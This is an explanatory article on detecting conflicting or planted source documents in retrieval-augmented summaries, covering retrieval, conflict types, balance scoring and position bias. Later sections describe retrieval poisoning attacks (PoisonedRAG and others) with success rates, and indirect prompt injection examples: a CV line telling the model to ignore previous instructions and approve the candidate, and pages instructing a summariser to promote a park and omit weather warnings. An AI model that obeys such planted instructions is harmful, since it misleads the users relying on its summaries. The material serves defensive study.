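# Detecting conflicting or adversarial source documents from a language model's summaries and activations

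## How source documents reach a summary, and how they can conflict or be planted

Detecting conflicting or adversarial source documents means using a language model's summary, or the computation behind it, to tell whether the documents disagree or whether someone planted one to mislead. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. People now use these models to summarise search results, inboxes and company files, often without anyone checking the documents first.

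Source documents usually reach a summary through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents related to a request and a language model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that what a model has learned is fixed once training ends, so a client's files or yesterday's news must come from outside. The text the system gives the model along with the request, here the source documents, is called the context.

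*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger of planted documents with the question "What is the name of the highest mountain?" Suppose a user asks for a summary of the sources on this question and the system fetches five web pages. Three give Mount Everest, at 8,849 metres. An older page gives Everest at 8,848 metres, the usual figure before China and Nepal announced a new survey in 2020. The fifth gives Mount Fuji, because an attacker wrote it to get "Fuji" into the answer. The older page's figure is an honest discrepancy, while the Fuji page is a planted document, which many papers call poisoned or adversarial.

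### From the collection to the context

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages, called chunks, and indexes them. Cutting at a fixed length is fast and predictable but, as Tang and colleagues note, it cuts content off mid-thought. This can make passages seem to conflict when the full documents don't. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got short snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events in the company's history.

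The retriever looks for passages that resemble the question. In the common version that Tan and colleagues describe, one encoder turns the question $q$ into an embedding $E_q(q)$, a vector that represents its meaning, and another turns each passage $p_i$ into $E_p(p_i)$. The retriever computes $sim(E_q(q), E_p(p_i))$ for every passage, usually as a cosine or a dot product, and passes on the $k$ passages with the highest scores. Tan and colleagues set $k$ to five. The retriever doesn't check whether a passage is true, so the Fuji page gets through if its wording is close enough to the question. An attacker can arrange that by writing the question into the page.

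Next the system assembles the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step as removing duplicates, preferring recent or relevant sources, and bundling the chosen passages with their origin and date. With the date, a reader or a model can work out why the old page gives a different figure, 8,848 metres.

In a simple system the designer fixes these steps in advance, but in an agent the model decides while running whether to search, what to search for and how often. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes this loop for research agents. The agent sends a query, a search tool returns a list of documents, and a reranker selects the better ones. These are added to the context and influence both the agent's later reasoning and its decision to search again. A planted page retrieved in the first search can therefore affect which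 pages later searches retrieve.

### From the context to the finished text

The model splits the context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are called activations. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each one. To update a token's vector, the model mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights set how much comes from each. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. If the summary so far reads "The highest mountain is Mount", the probabilities might be 0.93 for Everest and 0.05 for Fuji, or the reverse.

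Each stage produces something measurable. The activations are available first, before the model writes any of the summary. Tan and colleagues record them at every layer for the last input token, reasoning that this token's vectors condense the whole context. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) records only the last layer.

Attention weights come one per pair of tokens, so somebody has to add them up before they reveal anything about documents. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, define the attention density of document $D_k$, with $L_k$ tokens, as

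$$\text{density}_k = \frac{W_k}{L_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{j \in D_k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{t,j}$$

where $W_k$ is the total weight that the document's tokens collect, $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight on context token $j$ when the model produces output token $t$, and $T$ is the length of the output. Dividing by $L_k$ stops a long page from winning on length. If the Fuji page has 200 tokens and collects a total weight of 30, its density is 0.15. An Everest page of 400 tokens with the same total has 0.075.

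The token probabilities come next. The simplest summary of them, again from Ren and colleagues, is the mean

$$P_{mean} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

or the average probability of each output token $y_t$, given the context $X$ and the output so far. Four tokens at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.0 average 0.85. A high value means that the model's prediction was firm, which is a different thing from its being right. Levi uses TokenSAR, a score that weights each token's improbability by its importance to the meaning, so that doubt over "Fuji" counts for more than doubt over "the".

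The summary text comes last. Anyone can read it, or use a small second model to embed it and compare the embedding with those of other summaries.

### Who can measure what

Levi sorts defenders into three levels of access: those who see only the text, those who also get the token probabilities, and those who can read the activations. The newest commercial models largely no longer provide the probabilities, which Levi describes as often available. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude models through OpenAI's software, labels both request fields for token probabilities "Ignored". On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing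 logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned token probabilities but the newer models did not. The reply was that this is intended for the 3.X models.

Reading activations and attention weights requires running the model, either as the company that provides it or by using an open-weight model on one's own hardware. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend their method to providers.

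Outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-5, but there is a partial workaround. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take each summary written by a closed model and measure the probability that a small open model assigns to it when given different subsets of the source documents. Anyone can do this, but the results describe the small model's computation. They reflect how the original model used its sources only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

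### Honest disagreement

Conflict here means a disagreement between documents in the same context, whatever the cause. It is common. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 queries, retrieved about nine search results for each, and had expert annotators label the results. The annotators flagged 297 of the queries (65%) for conflict. The figure is high partly because the team picked queries that were likely to produce conflict, and partly because it includes 115 cases where the sources complement one another and a single person could accept them all. Of the remaining 182, 115 involve conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 involve outdated information, and 5 involve misinformation. Nearly all the disagreements flagged by a detector that responded to every one would therefore be honest.

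Yang and colleagues divide conflicts more finely, into six types, and provide a dataset of 5,781 cases. They also separate explicit conflicts, which a reader can spot by comparing the documents directly, from implicit ones, which take at least two steps of reasoning across documents to detect.

| Type | What sets it apart | Example from the dataset | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some of the evidence is factually wrong | A real finding that metformin helps reverse lung fibrosis in mice, against two fabricated rebuttals | 37.1% |
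| Inferential | The clash appears only on combining several pieces of evidence | Whether a choral conductor loved music, from seven statements that pull different ways | 25.4% |
| Temporal | Each piece is true for its own date | Which university a researcher attended in 2030, from accounts of different periods | 93.5% |
| Granularity | The answers are compatible but differ in detail | A broad syndrome and the specific pathogen behind it, both correct as diagnoses | 7.4% |
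| Perspective | The stances on one question are incompatible | Whether to extend the school day | 49.5% |
| Ambiguity | The documents concern different things with one name | Peter Cusack the musician and Peter Cusack the rugby league player | 0.0% |

A conflict is temporal if every document was true at some time, as with the old page in the running example. The Fuji page was never true, so it is misinformation. Perspective conflicts involve incompatible stances, whereas granularity conflicts involve compatible claims, such as a general and a specific diagnosis. A summary should describe everyone or everything that an ambiguous name refers to, but it should resolve an inferential conflict by reaching the one correct conclusion. Misinformation and temporal conflicts also have a correct answer. For perspective, granularity and ambiguity, Yang and colleagues want a balanced summary instead.

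Papers draw these boundaries differently, so their rates of conflict are hard to compare. For example, Cattan and colleagues do not count a difference in detail, such as "April 1912" against "Wednesday 10th April 1912", as a conflict, while Yang and colleagues have a separate category for it.

A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) follows the survey literature in calling this context-memory conflict, and distinguishes it from conflict between documents (inter-context) and from a model's inconsistent answers to rewordings of one question (intra-memory). To find a context-memory conflict, *ReCon* (2026) first asks the model the question without any documents and treats the reply as the model's memory. If the reply is Everest, the Fuji page conflicts with the model's memory as well as with the other documents.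 Another model might reply differently, so whether a document creates a context-memory conflict depends on the model.

*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) argues for detecting conflicts between the documents and the model's memory before correcting for them, because only some inputs contain one. A method that always pushes the model towards its documents helps when there is a conflict but causes wrong answers when there is none.

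### Planted documents

None of the six types shows whether a source was meant to deceive. One of the five misinformation cases that Cattan and colleagues found was a page that gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of a television season, when the season actually ended that day. That could have been an honest mistake. An attacker can also make a falsehood look like another type of conflict. If the Fuji page carries last month's date and mentions a new survey, the conflict looks temporal, with the Everest pages out of date. A summarizer that follows the sensible rule for temporal conflicts, to prefer the newest source, will then choose the attacker's page.

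Planted false content does not always produce a conflict. Tan and colleagues tested cases where between one and all five of the retrieved texts were poisoned. When all five are Fuji pages, the documents agree with each other and conflict only with the model's memory. If the question is about a private file that the model never saw in training, there is no conflict at all.

A source document can also contain instructions planted for the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the document's text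 as tokens in one sequence, with no built-in boundary between them. Fact-checking the CV could miss the planted line, since everything else in it could be true.

### What the attacker can do

In the usual threat model, the attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot change the model. In Tan and colleagues' version, the attacker chooses a set of target questions and the desired answer to each, and can inject several texts per question. The attacker does not know which language model will process the texts but can inspect the retriever, which is realistic because many retrievers are public. Adding a document can be as easy as editing Wikipedia. Levi notes that with an email assistant, the attacker only has to send the victim an email. The document then stays in the collection and can affect every user whose request retrieves it.

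The defender sees the documents but does not know which question the attacker is targeting. A defender who knew that the target was the highest mountain could ask about it and check the answer, but one with a general collection would have to guess among all the questions the collection might be used to answer.

Experiments simplify this by controlling the number of planted documents. Levi starts with five sound documents per question and replaces them one at a time until most are planted. Ren and colleagues replace two of five. Both take their planted texts from PoisonedRAG, a published attack that writes false content to lead a model to a chosen wrong answer, so neither experiment tests planted instructions.

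### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Suppose one checks 1,000 document sets, of which 50 contain a planted document:

| | Attacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 38 |
| No alarm | 5 | 912 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacked cases that the detector flags, which is 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake, which is 38 of 950, or 4%. Because clean cases outnumber attacked ones nineteen to one, even a 4% false positive rate means that 38 of the 83 alarms are false.

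Papers differ in which cases they label as attacked. Tan and colleagues include a case only if the model gave the attacker's answer. Levi includes every set that contains a planted document, whether or not the output changed. A detector that responds only to successful attacks would do well under the first definition but could do badly under the second.

Unlike both rates, the AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked case above a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose three attacked cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacked case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

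An AUC also depends on which two groups the detector is separating. Yang and colleagues use it for probes, small classifiers trained on activations, that distinguish conflicting documents from consistent ones. Such a probe could separate those two groups perfectly and still give the old page and the Fuji page the same score.

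## What conflicting documents do to a summary

When source documents disagree, a language model's summary can misrepresent them in four main ways. It can let one document dominate, present a consensus that doesn't exist, give the majority view more than its fair share of the space, or weaken or omit a disputed claim.

One of the perspective conflicts that Yang and colleagues collected is about whether to extend the school day. Its six sources include a Chicago programme that raised maths results by giving struggling pupils double algebra lessons, a warning from American paediatricians about lost sleep, survey data on teacher burnout, and an estimate that longer days add only about two months' progress a year. If the summary is mostly about Chicago, one document dominates. "Experts agree that a longer day helps when schools plan it well" is smoothing. If four of the six sources leaned in favour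 and the summary reported only those four, it would over-represent the majority. A summary that never mentions sleep drops a disputed claim, and one that says only that "some have raised concerns about tiredness" weakens it. Every sentence in these summaries could be true, except the one claiming that experts agree.

Models often detect the conflict, so the problem often lies in what they then write. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models documents on both sides of a question, and the models flagged the contradiction more than 89.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues also found traces of conflict in the activations, which a later section covers.

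### How the Balance score works

Yang and colleagues built the ContextConflict dataset from ten existing datasets. About 70% of its 5,781 cases keep their original text, and GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates for the rest. The team ran seven models on the cases and scored accuracy on those with a correct answer. For the 3,030 cases of ambiguity, granularity and perspective, they used Balance, which measures how unevenly a summary draws on its documents.

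The calculation starts from a finished summary $R$ and a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, which serves as a scorer. The scorer reads a subset $S$ of the documents and computes how probable the summary is, as an average over its tokens $r_t$:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t=1}^{|R|} \log p(r_t \mid r_{<t}, \mathcal{E}_S)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_S$ is the text of the documents in $S$. If adding a document to the scorer's input makes the summary much more probable, the summary probably draws on that document.

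Removing each document once and measuring the drop would be simpler, but it fails when documents overlap. If two pages report the same fact, removing either one changes little, and both would seem not to matter. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. It adds document $i$ to every possible subset of the others and averages the gains:

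$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S+i) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of documents, the sum covers every subset $S$ that leaves out document $i$, and $S+i$ is that subset with document $i$ added. The fraction is the weight of each gain in the average.

Suppose the context contains the pages about the two Peter Cusacks, the musician and the rugby player. The scorer gives the summary an average log-probability of −3.0 with no documents, −1.4 with the musician's page, −2.6 with the player's page and −1.2 with both. The musician's page adds 1.6 on its own and 1.4 when added to the player's page, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The player's page adds 0.4 on its own and 0.2 when added to the musician's page, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 1.8, the full rise from no documents to both.

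The method then converts these values into shares by setting any negative values to zero and dividing each value by the total. A document's value can be negative if the summary contradicts it. The musician gets 1.5/1.8, or 83%, and the player gets 17%.

Finally, the shares go into a normalised Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income:

$$\text{Balance} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k-n-1)\, p_{(k)}$$

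where $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest share and $p_{(n)}$ the largest. For three documents with shares of 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11, the multipliers $(2k-n-1)$ are −2 for the smallest share, 0 for the middle one and 2 for the largest. The sum is −0.22 + 0 + 1.38 = 1.16, and dividing by $n-1 = 2$ gives 0.58. Three equal shares give 0, and a summary that draws on only one document gets 1. The name is confusing, because a high Balance means an unbalanced summary.

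With two documents, Balance is the gap between their shares, so a score of 0.20 corresponds to a 60/40 split and 0.40 to a 70/30 split.

### How far to trust the score

Two people rated how much each document contributed to 108 of the summaries. Yang and colleagues compared their ratings with the metric's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The metric agreed modestly with each person (0.52 and 0.50). The two people agreed no better with each other (0.52), so the metric is about as good as a second human rater.

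The absolute values are less reliable than the agreement suggests. On perspective conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 12.9 out of 100 in the human ratings and 31.0 in the automatic scoring of the full set. Part of the difference may come from the 1-to-5 rating scale. A rater who thinks one of two documents contributed nothing still has to give it a 1, so the human score can't go above 67.

The models' ranking on perspective conflicts also depends on which model does the scoring. GPT-OSS-20B is the second least balanced of the seven models with the default scorer but the most balanced with Gemma-2B. Yang and colleagues' claim that the ranking barely changes with the scorer does hold for ambiguity. Llama-3.1-8B comes last with all three scorers on all three types of conflict. The score can separate a weak model from a strong one, but small gaps between strong models mean little.

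### Results by model and conflict type

The table gives Balance as a percentage for ambiguity, granularity and perspective conflicts, and accuracy for the other three types.

| Model | Ambiguity (Balance, lower is better) | Granularity (Balance) | Perspective (Balance) | Misinformation (accuracy) | Temporal (accuracy) | Inferential (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 43.6 |
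| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 24.8 |

No model scores close to 0, though 0 may be an unrealistic target. Documents differ in how much they contain, and one of the prompts Yang and colleagues used specifies only two or three sentences, too few to cover five or six sources adequately. They give no score for summaries written by people, so it is hard to say how much of a score of 20 or 30 is a fault.

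When documents conflict because of ambiguity, the larger GPT-OSS and Llama models write clearly more balanced summaries than the smaller ones. Size helps much less with perspective conflicts, where all seven models score between 29.8 and 36.9. These conflicts involve the political and social questions on which a lopsided summary does the most harm.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. The accuracy figures are likely to be outdated, because models have become much better at reasoning over several documents since then. The Balance figures may be less outdated, because model size made little difference in the perspective cases, but this is a guess.

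### The advantage of coming first

Most of the imbalance that Yang and colleagues found favours the first document. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first document accounts for 69.0% of the total contribution in ambiguity conflicts, 38.4% in granularity conflicts and 35.0% in perspective conflicts. These cases average about 3, 5 and 4.5 documents respectively, so equal shares would be roughly 34%, 19% and 22%. The first document therefore contributes about twice an equal share in the first two types and about one and a half times an equal share in the third. The team saw the same tendency in all seven models.

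There is an innocent explanation to rule out. The first document might simply be the best one, or describe the more famous Peter Cusack. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the documents at random and measuring again:

| First document's share after shuffling | Ambiguity | Granularity | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 35.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 27.4% | 46.5% |

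The advantage remains. It shrinks by ten points in Llama's ambiguity cases, so content may have explained some of it, but it grows in the perspective cases. Random reordering therefore only changes which document benefits. The benefits may even out over thousands of summaries, but each reader still gets a summary that leans towards one source for no good reason.

Experiments using other methods found the same preference. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with each set presented in all six possible orders. Each set contained one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Ma prompted the model for a neutral overview that "fairly represents all sides", but the summaries were still closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect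 was small to medium, with position explaining between 4% and 7% of the variation in similarity, and it appeared on only one of Ma's three measures. Word overlap and a test of factual consistency showed no significant difference, which suggests that order affected emphasis more than it affected facts.

When only one answer can be right, the order of the documents can affect whether the model finds it. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six small open models on 920 biomedical questions, each with one correct and one incorrect document. Every model did better with the correct document first, by 11.1 points on average. The gap ranged from 19.3 points for Phi-4 to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, where it could have been due to chance.

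That last figure may mean that newer models have less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The study placed one relevant document at different positions among 20. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points between the best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. The paper describes models that reason at length before answering as "nearly immune". But only one document in each set contained the answer. When several documents give conflicting answers, a model that can find a single answer in any position may still favour the first document. The bias also persists in some retrieval tasks of the kind the study used. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved text, and found them 16 to 26 points more accurate when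 the relevant passage came first than when it came last.

The favoured position isn't always the first. Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, had older models summarise sets of ten full news articles. GPT-4o covered the early articles best, but Llama 3.1 70B covered the last ones best. Yang and colleagues found that the same Llama model favours the first of several shorter texts, so the length of the input may explain the difference. A model's bias therefore needs to be measured on documents like the ones it will be used to summarise.

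### Faithful but one-sided

The usual check on a summary is faithfulness. A program splits the summary into small claims and counts how many the documents support. This catches invented claims, but it can miss every distortion described so far. On perspective conflicts, GPT-OSS-20B has the highest faithfulness of the seven models, at 92.5%, but the second worst Balance, because its summaries draw too much on the same documents.

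On misinformation conflicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most faithful model (89.9%) but the second least accurate (38.6%). This is possible because a model that repeats a falsehood from one of its documents is still faithful to its sources.

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the way most such checks pool the documents into one body of evidence. A claim then passes if any document supports it, even if three others contradict it. In the mountain example, "Everest is 8,848 metres high" passes because the old page supports it. ConflictScore compares each claim with each document separately and calculates the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.

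Liu and colleagues had models write three-paragraph reports from conflicting sources on 100 controversial topics, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. About half the claims in the reports also had a source against them (51% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B). Asking the models to consider all perspectives and hedge lowered these figures by less than two percentage points. A longer list of rules about attribution and caution did no better overall, and it made Qwen3-32B worse.

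These numbers probably overstate the problem, for a reason Liu and colleagues explain. A report might fairly say, "Source A recommends infinite scrolling, while source B advises against it." Splitting that sentence into small claims can produce two one-sided claims, which both count against the report. The better a model follows the instruction to attribute each view, the more often this can happen. The experiment still shows that contested claims are common in these reports, including those written by models from 2026, but it doesn't prove that instructions are useless.

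### Disagreement turned into consensus

Film reviews are useful for studying smoothing because critics often disagree without any of them being wrong. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. For about 40% of the films, critics gave opposing verdicts on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. Five models wrote summaries, and GPT-4.1 graded these from 1 to 10 on several criteria. These included coverage, which measures whether the critics' main opinions appear in the summary, and contrast, which measures whether the reader learns that the critics disagreed.

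In one method, the model answered a series of questions about the reviews and then wrote a summary from its answers. Four open models using this method scored between 4.3 and 5.3 for coverage but only between 2.0 and 2.8 for contrast. Their summaries included many of the opinions but mostly left out that they conflicted.

In the other method, the model fused all the reviews directly into one summary, and contrast scores varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored 6.7, the two Qwen3 models 6.4 and 6.7, Llama-3.1-8B 3.3 and Llama-3.2-3B 1.2. A team that relied on a standard measure of similarity to the website's own summaries would miss these differences, because GPT-5 scored 0.84 on it and Llama-3.2-3B 0.83.

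Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries of 50 films for which the methods had produced clearly different results. GPT-5 was the most systematic at separating majority from minority opinions. The Llama models often smoothed over the disagreement and strongly favoured the majority. Some of their summaries were also incomplete or broken, so their lowest scores partly reflect poor writing in general. The team didn't test a plain request to summarise the reviews, so the study is weak evidence of how much smoothing an ordinary user would see. Their remedy, which works out the critics' collective verdict before the model starts writing, is one of the possible responses to an alarm.

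*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) supports the finding about majorities on a larger scale. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries consistently represented minority positions less well. A small model trained on human ratings scored the summaries. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's judgements (about 0.48), though far better than those of the general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges.

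National histories are a harder test because each side presents different facts as well as different opinions. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compares how different language editions of Wikipedia describe contested events. The Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada (1330) together contain 119 citations, only two of which appear in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of citations support the Romanian side. Someone who reads only one edition may not realize that there is a dispute.

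For the experiment on summaries, the team took conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the Ottoman camp in 1462. The Romanian article treats it as a victory and the Turkish one as a failed assassination. A language model then wrote summaries under four different instructions, and another graded them from 0 to 1:

| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
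|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, attribute each claim, don't resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model often adopted one side's account of the dispute. The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because Creanga and colleagues define neutrality as attributing claims to each side without endorsing either, which is nearly what that row's instruction tells the model to do. The experiment also covers only one event. The result for a historian's tone is more interesting because that instruction did almost as well without mentioning conflict.

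Instructions helped much more here than they did for Liu and colleagues, partly because the scoring differs. Creanga and colleagues reward wording such as "Romanian sources state X", which Liu and colleagues' scoring can penalise. The tasks also differ. Creanga and colleagues gave the model a list of claims already matched into conflicting pairs, while Liu and colleagues gave it whole documents, from which it had to work out what was in dispute.

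### What gets weakened or left out

Every summary omits something, but an omission distorts the sources when it falls on one side of a dispute or removes a condition on which a claim depends. In *MoDS*, for example, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to summarise six documents for and against enlarging the European Union. Its summary cited three of them and mostly gave arguments in favour.

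Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether summaries of ten news articles contained answers to questions on which the articles offer different perspectives. With all ten articles in one prompt, GPT-4o's summaries contained answers to 55% of the questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's 48% and Llama 3.1 70B's 24%. These are old models, and current ones should do better.

Conditions that a summary leaves out are harder to spot. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes reports in which the sources support every individual claim, but the conclusion sounds decisive where the evidence was mixed or conditional. Medical summaries have done this by omitting the disease subtype. If a drug works against one subtype but not another, a source supports the statement "the drug is effective", but the statement could still mislead a doctor.

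### When balance is the wrong goal

In the mountain example, unlike the earlier ones, a more balanced summary would be worse. A perfect Balance of 0 would require the Fuji page to contribute as much to the summary as each of the four Everest pages. A summary that says "sources differ on whether the highest mountain is Everest or Fuji" would be neutral and well attributed, but it would wrongly suggest that the answer is in doubt.

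This is false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if it were open. Researchers who measure balance try to keep such questions out of their tests. Yang and colleagues apply their score only where every document deserves to be represented. Balepur and colleagues restrict their task to questions on which both answers are equally valid, and give "Is the earth flat?" as an example that doesn't qualify. This works for a dataset, where somebody has checked the questions beforehand, but a deployed system has to determine whether a question is settled, often using only the documents in dispute.

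Even a real dispute can contain questions of fact. Creanga and colleagues distinguish disagreements about interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from contradictions about facts, such as how many soldiers died. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500, averaging them produces 8,250, which neither source supports. The summary should report both numbers and attribute each to its source, without implying that they are equally credible. If one account is demonstrably pseudohistory, the summary should identify it as such.

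Rules for ranking evidence give medicine a partial answer. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) is a set of 3,602 questions about studies whose findings agree, seem to clash or really do clash. For the real clashes, expert reviewers chose the better-supported conclusion, for instance by preferring a randomised trial to a preliminary finding, and dropped cases without a clear winner. A model that answers one of these questions with "the evidence is mixed" is therefore wrong. When the findings only seem to clash, for example because two teams used different types of cell, the right response is to state the condition under which each finding holds, rather than balance them or pick one.

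A model that relies on how many documents support a claim, rather than how reliable they are, can reach the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After a prompt pointed out that the sources disagreed, the model reexamined them, found several authoritative-looking pages that described chewing as illegal, and switched to the wrong answer. ConflictScore itself gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a reference work, a limitation its developers acknowledge.

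Models don't necessarily fall into false balance on their own. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users sceptical of established science, and none of them gave a both-sides answer. Llama stated the scientific consensus about three times as often. But the pressure came from the user, and the models could rely on what they had learned in training. Conflicting documents put a different kind of pressure on a model, especially when it is instructed to treat every source equally. That instruction makes sense for film reviews, but with the five pages about mountains it would guarantee the Fuji page a fifth of the summary.

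## What planted documents do to a summary

A planted document can do more damage in a summary than in a list of search results. In a list, the Fuji page is one link among five, and a reader who sees four links to Everest can ignore it. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) point out in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* that a summary removes this separation, because the model merges its sources into a single narrative. A sentence based on the Fuji page then looks like the sentences around it. The page can also change the wording of sentences based on other sources, for example if the model starts to call Everest "the traditional answer".

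A planted document's low search rank also offers less protection when a model summarizes the results. Few people click on the fifth link, but a model reads the fifth document along with the first, even if it often gives the fifth less weight.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what to do in Paris today. Three sources warn of severe weather and advise people to stay indoors. Two others promote a new outdoor amusement park and instruct the model to feature the park and leave out everything else. A summariser that followed these instructions would recommend the park without mentioning the warning, even though most of its sources advised staying indoors. The example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how often simpler versions of this attack work.

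### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) sets two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must select the planted text for the target question, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. For example, an attacker might want the model to name Mount Fuji as the world's highest mountain. A persuasive essay on Fuji fails if it never mentions height and the retriever doesn't select it, and a page that matches the question but gives Everest as the answer also fails. Several of the detectors in later sections are tested on the paper's planted texts.

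The attack needs very little text. In the best-known experiment, the collection held 2,681,468 clean passages, and the attacker added five texts for each target question. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, compared with less than 70% for each of the five rival attacks tested. Five texts can be enough because they only have to outrank the few passages that the retriever would otherwise have chosen for that question.

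The 97% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it came from PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and got 62%. They think the change of model probably explains the difference.

### How sound documents change the odds

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 attacks, using 100 target questions for each type of attack. They chose questions that the system did not already answer the way the attacker wanted. They then made the attacks harder by adding to the collection more texts that gave the correct answer. The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google.

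| What the planted texts contain | Original collection | Five correct texts added per question | Still more correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content (PoisonedRAG) | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| An instruction to give the attacker's answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| False content written so that each text works alone (CorruptRAG-AK) | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| An instruction to refuse to answer | 85% | 3% | 2% |

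Unlike the others, the last attack aims to make the system reply that it doesn't know, which could be enough to hide an unwelcome fact.

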